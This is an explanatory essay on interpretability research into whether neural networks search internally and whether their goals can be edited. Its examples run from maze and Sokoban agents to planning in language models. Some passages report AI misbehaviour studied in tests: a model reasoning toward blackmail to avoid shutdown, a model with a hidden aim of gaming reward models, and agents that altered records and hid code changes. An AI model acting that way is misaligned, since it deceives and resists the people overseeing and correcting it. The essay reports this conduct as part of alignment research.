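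They also tried to change how strongly the agent pursued each goal. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations, which gave them a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations as it moved through the maze made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, while adding it had no noticeable effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding that one strengthened the agent's attraction to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it is unclear whether such edits change the agent's goal or only its information about the maze.

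Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent without knowing how its later layers turn a location into a route, or whether it was searching.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a smaller network that marks dead ends as closed and then closes any junction whose branches are all closed, until only the route remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but it can do nothing else. Whether this counts as search is debatable, because the network never compares complete routes, since a maze without loops has only one route between two points.

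### Evidence of planning in Sokoban

That maze project started the research on Sokoban. Each level of the puzzle has four boxes to push onto four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The networks in this research learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. These recurrent networks carry activations from one move to the next and run their three main layers three times before each move.

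Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of this kind with 1.29 million weights. They gave it six extra "thinking steps" at the start of each level, in which it saw the opening position again but could not move. This raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without these steps, the agent often started a level by walking in a circle without touching a box. The extra steps removed about 75% of these early circles, so the agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time.

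These results suggest that the network plans, but do not prove it. A reader of *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the same work, asked whether the network might use the time only to extract more complicated features from the current position, as a network with more layers could. Answering that question required examining the network's internals.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did so with a separately trained network of the same design. They trained one set of probes to read, for each square, whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Another set read the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both sets did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed information that was not easy to read from the board.

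Together, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and became more accurate during thinking steps. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

### Edits to the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They used their probes' vectors to write "never" on squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

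| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Agent pushes the box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random vectors of similar size succeeded 28% to 34% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing, and the results varied widely between attempts.

These levels were simple and made for the experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on standard hard levels. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent's behaviour changed as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Edits to the agent's own planned direction succeeded much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures.

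All these edits changed the route, but the boxes still had to go to the targets. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. Rewriting a plan is therefore a poor substitute for rewriting a goal, because the process that produced the first plan remains and will tend to undo the edit.

### How the network builds a plan

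In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, four of the same researchers examined the 2024 network in much more detail. They found that individual channels store the plan, so they could read it without probes. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

They classed 59 of the network's 96 main channels as path channels. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered the rate by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Direct edits to the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% they had achieved with probes.

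The network builds the plan in roughly four steps:

1. It puts short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. It extends each piece by one square at a time. A box that moves right ends up one square to the right, and the weights that extend a "right" path shift its activations by exactly that amount.
3. It puts negative values at walls and other obstacles. These spread back along a path that has hit an obstacle and erase it, which lets another path grow.
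4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The second and third steps amount to part of a transition model, a model of what each action does to the board. The third step is the backtracking in the earlier example of a path hitting a wall. The researchers also tested this backtracking on cases from 512 levels by making the negative values positive. This kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store moves far in the future, and in 48.9% for channels that store the next few moves.

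They found similar structures in four other networks with the same design. Their account is still incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the channels and do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Networks with a different design, or trained on a different game, might plan differently.

### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not do this. They had found no representation of how good each plan was, and the thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of positions A\* had to expand.

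In the later paper, the researchers describe competing paths, a way of choosing between them, and something like a value function, which estimates how good an option is. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because it plans internally and its learned values differ from the reward. The weights were the same in both papers, but the researchers had learned more about them and changed what they were willing to count as an evaluation.

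They also describe the path channels as either plans or scores. A high value in the "right" channel can be a step in a plan or a score for pushing right from that square. Under the second description, the network resembles agent B in the row of squares, which moves towards higher scores. The difference is that the Sokoban network computes new scores for each level.

The agent loses 0.1 points of reward per step, so an ordinary value would be lower for a longer path, but the channels do not record length. The network usually picks the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner. To confirm this, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths of 7 and 13 steps, each two squares short of completion, and it picked the 13-step path.

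The evidence that this network plans is strong, but the evidence that it has an "explicitly represented" objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer, is weaker. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call what they found "sort of a value function", though they still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the weights that start paths at targets and stop them there. Nobody has identified a separate variable that holds this aim and could hold a different one.

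### Whether anyone has redirected the Sokoban network

*Searching for Goals* states that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that every level has the same goal, so during training the network never needed an input specifying what to do with the boxes.

However, the positions of the targets do vary between levels, and the network has eight channels that mostly mark targets, sometimes along with boxes or the agent. Researchers could write a false target into these channels, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, and see whether the agent pushes a box to it. If that worked, people could give the network any goal that amounts to putting boxes on chosen squares. It would not help with a goal such as staying away from the boxes. The Sokoban papers describe edits to routes and moves, but apparently none of them tried this.

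Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to a goal edit when they used a probe to change which target came next. The intervention had the intended effect in 4.6% of cases on average, and in 13.2% by the more generous count. Even a successful edit would only have changed the order in which the agent filled the existing targets. The probe may also have caused the failures, since the later paper found that the earlier probes relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

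The researchers have used their understanding of the network to make it better at its existing goal. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards and could solve a long zig-zag level only up to 15 by 15, because its paths faded as they grew. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25. *Pacing outside the box* describes changing the goals of such networks as a longer-term aim.

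### Reflexes in a Craftax agent

*Searching for Goals* reports a direct attempt at retargeting, inspired by Wentworth's proposal. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where it must survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. The author chose the game hoping that its many tasks would encourage long-term reasoning that could serve different goals.

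The author first looked for the agent's current goal in the activations by listing some plausible goals and training linear probes to detect them. The probes were highly accurate, but probes given only the raw observation did equally well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it clear what to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors also did not make it pursue other goals.

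The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The comparison between probes is weak evidence for this, since a probe could hardly have beaten the baseline even if the agent stored its goal. The failure to steer the agent is better evidence, but it shows only that these vectors were not usable as goal inputs.

The second approach was to edit the weights, in three steps:

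1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else. Penalize changes to the weights so that the copy stays close to the original.
2. Find the weights that changed most and transplant them into the original agent.
3. Measure how well the edited agent does on the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well as the retrained copy. Examples of edited agents include ones that hunt cows, make torches or build bridges across water.

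This did change what the agent pursued, but it differs from what Wentworth had in mind. Someone had to train the agent on the new goal before there was anything to transplant, so the edit could not replace training. The small number of weights is also less striking because a penalty on the size of the changes can itself cause training to concentrate them in a few places.

The author found no common set of "goal weights" that could take an arbitrary goal. Different goals seemed to have their own weights. The author thinks these weights probably hold reflexes that respond immediately to the situation, so retraining on coal, for example, may only strengthen the reflexes for gathering coal. If so, the method can promote goals for which the agent already has reflexes, but it is unclear how it could add an entirely new goal. The author calls the results inconclusive on whether the agent has editable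 goal information.

### Search and goal edits compared

| Network | Did researchers find search? | Did a goal edit work? |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | They did not establish how it finds routes | Partly: changing one activation often redirected the agent |
| Sokoban | Yes, on a fairly broad definition | Apparently untested: edits to the plan worked, but edits to the next target mostly failed |
| Craftax | No | Not through activations; transplanted weights worked for goals the agent had been retrained on |

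Nobody has given a new goal to the network with the best evidence of search. The successful edits were in networks where nobody had found a search, so people can evidently redirect a network without first finding a search in it. But no row has a clear yes in both columns, so none of these experiments carries out Wentworth's plan in full.

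## Goals, plans and edits in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each prediction takes one run through the model's layers, called a forward pass. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model works as an agent, ordinary software gives it instructions, carries out the actions it chooses, returns the results and runs it again.

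Search could happen at any of these levels. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. Within a forward pass, the model might compare several ways to continue a line of code. In its written reasoning, it might list a few fixes and choose one. The agent's software might run the model ten times and keep the attempt that passes the most tests.

The goal takes a different form in each case. In the software, it is a set of tests that anyone can read and replace. In the written reasoning, it is partly text, which includes the user's request and whatever the model has written about it. The goal consists entirely of activations and weights only within the forward pass, and even there the model may have just copied it from the text.

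So "the internal search" may not refer to one thing in a system like this. Wentworth's advice to retarget only the outermost call doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Taken literally, the outermost call belongs to the software, and a new sentence in the instructions is enough to change its goal, but the model still determines how it responds to that sentence.

### Search in written reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional scenario used to test Anthropic's Claude models. A model with the goal of serving American interests reads emails revealing that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one excerpt, the model reasons that it could not serve American interests after a shutdown, and chooses blackmail.

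After further training, the model clearly carried out a search. It wrote out five options, including blackmail, telling the leadership about the affair, and complying. It then discussed each one and chose to comply.

The stated goal was the same in both excerpts, but the standard for judging the options differed. That standard came from training, so someone who could edit only the instructions would have had limited control over the search.

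The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. In a different example, the model began with a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. In such a case, changing the goal in the written steps might not change the answer.

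Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in the *Interpretability team priorities update* from Anthropic in December, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If some of that ability is search, that search takes place in the activations, where people cannot simply read the goal.

### Replacing a planned word

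The best-known evidence of planning in a language model's activations comes from rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know when the model had selected "rabbit".

To find out, the researchers broke the activations down into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. Steering these features at other tokens had no effect.

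They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the new line ended with the injected word. The words before it in the line changed too. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", the model with "green" injected continued "And all the world is wet and green".

Within a single line, the planned word works much like a goal input. Setting it changes the line's last word, and the rest of the model still writes a sensible line leading up to it. In the poem as a whole, though, the word is only a step in the larger task of writing a line that rhymes. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "fall", so the edit disrupted that task without giving the model a different one. Nothing suggests that the edit would affect what the model did after the poem.

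### The same couplet from different mechanisms

Other language models can write rhyming couplets without planning them in this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning without written reasoning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

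One study tested the Qwen-3 family of open models. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The version with 14 billion weights produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold made it more likely where a model had failed. So the models were doing a little backward planning.

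In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen models usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the features for that sound toward a different one produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models showed forward planning but almost no backward planning.

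A reader cannot tell from the finished couplets alone whether the model chose the rhyme at the start of the line or near the end. The two mechanisms are like agents A and B in the row of squares, which behaved identically until someone edited them.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared such edits across three families of open models. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. The probes did well in the largest model of each family. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, as in an interchange intervention.

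| Model | Can probes read the rhyme at the line break? | Highest rate of the new rhyme after an edit there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Near zero |

The Qwen and Llama models contained the information at the line break but did not use it, whereas an edit to the last word of the first line changed their rhymes. In Gemma, an edit to that word worked only in the earlier layers, and from around layer 30 an edit to the line break worked instead. The 63% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of poems (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is clear.

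Even in Gemma, a small edit could miss the mechanism. Replacing the output of any one attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) at the line break had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of the three heads that attended most to the rhyming word. Replacing five at once produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In the row of squares, editing only one of the three voting planners also missed the mechanism.

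Whether most models plan also depends on the definition of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) presents evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Steering changed the rhyme or answer a model was heading for, and the study also tracked the words leading up to it, such as "an" before "elephant". Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets suggest that changing the final word can be easier than getting the model to prepare for the new one.

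Their results also weaken the case for a single search process, and are some evidence against Wentworth's expectation that training would favour one compact procedure that serves many purposes. They describe the models' planning abilities as "piecemeal" because the mechanism for "a" and "an" differs from the one for couplets. They think larger models first learn to plan on common tasks where planning most improves their predictions.

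This is only modest evidence about current systems, because all of these models are much less capable than the frontier models of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning grew with model size. They suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, may encourage planning because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. In ordinary training on text, the model is given the correct previous word even if it would have chosen a worse one.

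### An agent with its goal in the text

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which all three levels matter. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn in text. At each step the model saw the whole maze, wrote some reasoning, and chose a direction. The goal square was marked in the text, so the researchers could change the goal by moving the mark.

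The model chose an optimal move, as determined using A\*, 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model can pursue a goal at any location specified in the text.

Some mazes also had a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. There were few wrong moves, though, and some would have gone that way by chance. In another set of mazes, which had two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

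Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, the prompt can set the model's goal, but training has left a second way for other aims to affect its behaviour.

The researchers also looked for the goal inside the model. A probe with one hidden layer placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. It also identified about 70% of the squares in a maze correctly. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached 39%. The model therefore seems to encode this information non-linearly, although a more flexible probe can also compute more of the answer itself.

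On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe reconstructed. Many of the errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. If so, retargeting the model to correct them would change its goal when the fault is in its map.

Plans were harder to recover. A probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from activations just after the written reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations just before it. But probing predicted the first five moves correctly at best about 7% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. That is well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but weak evidence of a detailed plan. The model may work out much of the route in text as it goes.

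Finally, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by overwriting its activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Editing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they edited every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the answer. Overwriting every layer at the maze tokens is close to showing the model a different maze, so it does not reveal a separate place inside the model where the goal could be set. These experiments were preliminary, so such a place might still exist.

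### Suppressing a hidden aim

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to editing a lasting objective, in a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The other researchers trained their model on fictional documents about a study of reward models' biases, such as scoring poems higher when they end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases. It began to exploit others as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

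One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic. When they presented the same text without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one of 100 cases. This aim therefore seemed to be present in every conversation, unlike a planned rhyme.

Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another example, the model had answered a question about law schools and then changed the subject. Without the edit, 42% of its continuations told the user to call emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and 56% encouraged the user to vote. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

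This weakened something like a long-run aim but did not replace it with another. The researchers also knew what to look for, because the training documents described the biases.

The model had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, even for soup. Most of the push towards "chocolate" came from pathways that did not depend on the bias features. Suppressing those features still changed the soup answer to "vegetables", but the more direct pathways remained and might have been enough to produce "chocolate" in another recipe.

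### Changing aims by training

Developers change a model's aims mostly by training it. To stop Claude models from choosing blackmail, sabotage and similar actions in fictional dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI avoids misconduct in situations like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
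| The same type of situation, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples differed most from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. They also led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. By contrast, training on situations like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. After that training, a model could therefore do well on the test and still be misaligned.

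The quality of the explanations also mattered. Kutasov and colleagues tried leaving out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, a document on how it should behave and why. Without that step, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. In their other experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

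Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied why the same examples can lead to different aims. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes one of their experiments. Two copies of a model learned the same cheese preferences, but one had first read documents that attributed those preferences to pro-American values, while the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy then became more pro-American on policy questions, and the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

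This is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The cheese choices fitted both sets of values, so the examples could not determine which set the model would learn without the assumption that the documents supplied.

How far this approach extends is uncertain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI tended to disappear after training for reasoning, and did not carry over to realistic tests. OpenAI's later training differed from Anthropic's, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

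Anthropic followed up its work on blackmail by simulating other uses of AI agents, and some agents altered records and hid changes to code. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training can therefore change a model's aims without anyone knowing where the model stores them, but it is hard to tell how widely the change applies. Retargeting the search was meant to avoid this problem by setting the goal directly.

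### The missing goal input

Nobody has located a general goal input in a frontier model, one that people can set to a wide range of long-term goals across different tasks.

The prompt is general in this sense, but it is outside the model. Since people give language models new goals all the time, training may well produce an internal representation of the current instruction. Overwriting that representation could redirect the model to another task. But this might be no better than rewriting the prompt, because the model could still judge its options by the same underlying standards. In the blackmail scenario, those standards determined whether the model threatened Kyle or accepted the shutdown. They could depend on one variable or be spread across many heuristics that training shaped separately.

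Some leading interpretability teams have moved away from the work most likely to answer this question. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms in full. It now puts more effort into monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.

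Tools for reading activations have nonetheless improved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this helped them find cases where Claude's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The second model might be able to convert a goal written in ordinary language into activations, but researchers would still have to find a place where the rest of the network would use those activations as its goal.

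## What a successful edit shows about search

Researchers can write a new goal into a network and see the network pursue it without having found its search. The edit may have worked in a place that the network does not normally use for its goal, or it may have changed something other than a goal. Even a real change of goal can succeed without search, as it did in agent D, which only stores predicted visits.

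### Edits that work in the wrong place

A localization is the claim that a network holds a behaviour or concept at a particular place. Researchers often support such a claim by editing that place and checking that the behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests how good this evidence is, using Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions.

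The model has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote its answers, they shifted the activations of those heads in the direction that separates true answers from false ones. They scored the answers on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so the model could not score well by avoiding the question.

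Editing the chosen heads made the answers more truthful. The same edit at 16 random heads, repeated with 16 different random sets, often made no noticeable difference. Editing the chosen heads worked better than editing random ones by a margin that would almost never arise by chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the chosen heads hold something like truthfulness.

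However, the probes and the pushes came from the same activations. A head with a poor probe would probably also get a poor push, even if a better push at that head would have worked. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit itself, to find the best change they could make at a given set of heads. In each layer, the trained edit adds this to the output:

⟨a, o⟩ × W b

Here o is the list of outputs from all the heads in the layer, and W is the model's own matrix for passing those outputs on. Training sets a, which determines how strong the push is for a given input, and b, which determines the direction of the push. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researchers kept b at zero for all the other heads.

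With trained edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the same training applied to every head, but 16 random heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training all the heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

The single-head edits are a little less local than they sound, because *a* can respond to all 32 heads in the layer even when *b* changes only one. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection to what the model represents as true. The result covers only one behaviour in one fairly old model. Still, Wang and Veitch needed only one clear counterexample to show that a successful edit does not establish a location.

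They point out that "localized" can mean very different things. In the weakest sense, it means that an edit at this place can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows. In the strongest sense, it means that this place is the only one that matters, or at least a necessary one. The weak sense is enough for someone who only wants to steer a network, but being sure that the old goal can't affect behaviour by a second route requires something close to the strong one.

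### Facts that researchers can overwrite almost anywhere

An earlier paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap for facts. It used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", giving it a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If this brings "Seattle" back, the restored layers seem to carry the fact.

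Hase and colleagues next edited the weights of single layers to replace each fact with a false one. The tracing results barely predicted how well these edits worked, though edits should have worked best at the layers that tracing picked out if a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, the usual layer for this editing method, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

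These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

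They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If goals work the same way, researchers could write a goal into a place that had never held one.

A more recent study gives some reason to think location matters. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) examines language model agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user writes "Ship the Sam draft now", and the agent asks which draft the user means, although there is only one for Sam. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent was about to ask, then changed the activations along the probe's direction at a single layer, just before the reply.

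In five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, this turned between 72% and 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, while random directions changed at most 1 case in 74. The random pushes were smaller, which makes the comparison less decisive. At the weaker of the two strengths tested, the chosen direction changed only 12% to 20% of cases in four of the models and 75% in the fifth. In one of those four, a direction for the general style of reply worked far better than the chosen one.

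Even when Zavattari and colleagues had found an effective layer for steering, it was a poor guide to where to change the weights. They trained some copies of each model only in the layers around that layer and other copies in every layer. The restricted training was reliably better in only one of the five models.

The location of an edit therefore seems to matter more when the edit is simple. If researchers compute an edit from the network's existing activations, and it works at one place but not at others of the same kind, that is some evidence about the place. Success is very little evidence about the place when researchers train the edit until it works.

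### Redirecting a behaviour or installing one

A trained edit can also add a new behaviour. Wang and Veitch trained their edit on 6,560 pairs of true and false answers, which contain a lot of information about how the model should behave. In the row of five squares, a trained edit could change each of agent C's stored instructions to "go left", and C would walk to square 1 even though it has no goal for the edit to change.

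Edits can differ in how much of the new behaviour they specify. An edit that sends agent C somewhere new in a maze with a million positions might have to specify a million moves, whereas one that redirects agent A has to specify only a destination, because A works out the moves.

By this standard, the maze experiment is much better evidence of redirection than the trained edits in Alpaca. Mini and colleagues changed one activation, whose position in the grid set the destination. They tuned the size of the change by hand on a single maze, then used the same value for other targets and mazes. The network must therefore have supplied most of the moves. The Craftax transplants came from copies already trained on the new goals, so they may have contained much of the new behaviour.

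But an edit that specifies only a destination can work even if the network doesn't search. Like search, the heuristic "take whichever step brings you closest to the marked square in a straight line" can produce a whole sequence of moves from a single location.

### Whether the edit changed a goal or a belief

When the maze researchers first published their results, they described the edited channel as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. One reader thought it might simply record where the agent believes the cheese to be, because the channel's activations move when the cheese moves, as a belief about its location should.

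One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a target, which is normally where the cheese is. In this sense, changing the agent's record of the cheese's location is one way to retarget its motivation. The researcher added that every motivation must eventually break down into parts that do not look like motivations, so a channel that only marks a location can still be one of those parts. The researcher also argued that different cheese channels seem to start computations that encourage the agent to seek cheese under slightly different conditions, which would make them more than copies of one record.

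The reader accepted that goals consist of mechanical parts, but doubted that false beliefs would be a dependable way to control a more capable agent. For example, it is hard to say which false belief would make an agent put red balls in a blue basket. The researcher agreed, and did not think retargeting the search was a very practical plan for advanced AI anyway. The project was more about how training produces motivations.

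The maze agent is a poor test case because it attends to the cheese only to approach it, so a record of where the cheese is would have the same effect as a record of where to go. Suppose agent A wants a coin and has a record that the coin is on square 5. We can change the record to square 1, or leave the record alone and change the goal to "reach square 1". In both cases, A walks left from everywhere.

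If A gets a clear view of the coin on square 5, it can correct the false record and turn round, but with the new goal it keeps going left. Editing the goal could also give A the goal of avoiding coins, which no false record of the coin's position could do. In the maze experiment, the researchers held the edited activation in place at every step, so the network could not correct it.

The other edit subtracted a "cheese vector". A vector computed in one maze usually had little effect in another unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. We would expect this if subtracting the vector hides cheese at a particular location, rather than reducing a general desire for cheese. But the edited agent sometimes behaved differently from an agent in a maze without cheese, so hiding the cheese cannot be the whole explanation.

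Experiments can sometimes separate beliefs from the variables that drive behaviour. In four of their five models, Zavattari and colleagues found that the agent represented the request as clear even when it was about to ask what the user meant. Pushing that belief further towards "clear" in two of these models removed at most 1 of 74 unnecessary questions in one and none of 76 in the other, whereas editing the decision itself had removed most of them. In the fifth model, Phi-4, the agent tended to ask when it was less sure that the request was clear, so the same behaviour had a different cause.

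A belief edit would be a fragile substitute for a goal edit in Wentworth's plan, because a capable AI keeps receiving evidence about the world and could discover that the belief is false. Neither kind of edit is direct evidence of search, because a route planner and an agent that follows the straight-line heuristic both need to know where the coin is.

### How much one success should count

A successful edit is evidence of search only to the extent that it is more likely in a network that searches than in one that doesn't. Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that before the test we consider search and its absence equally likely. The probability of search after a success is then:

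P(search | success) = p / (p + q)

Here p is the chance that the edit works if the network searches, and q is the chance that it works if the network does not.

Suppose the target is close to places the agent already visits. An edit might work 80% of the time in a network that searches, but it could also work 60% of the time in one that uses heuristics. For example, Agent B's edit worked from square 2. Now suppose the target is far away and unlike anything in training. The edit might then work 70% of the time with search and 10% of the time with heuristics.

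| Illustrative test | Works if searching (p) | Works if not (q) | Probability of search after a success | Probability of search after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, familiar target | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Distant, untrained target | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The success with the nearby target barely changes the odds, from even to 4 to 3. It would take seven independent successes like it to shift the odds as much as one success with the distant target. Successes with nearby targets usually would not be independent, because a heuristic that handles one nearby target will probably handle the next one too.

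Many of the successes in the maze network were with targets near the agent's usual route, where a success says least about search.

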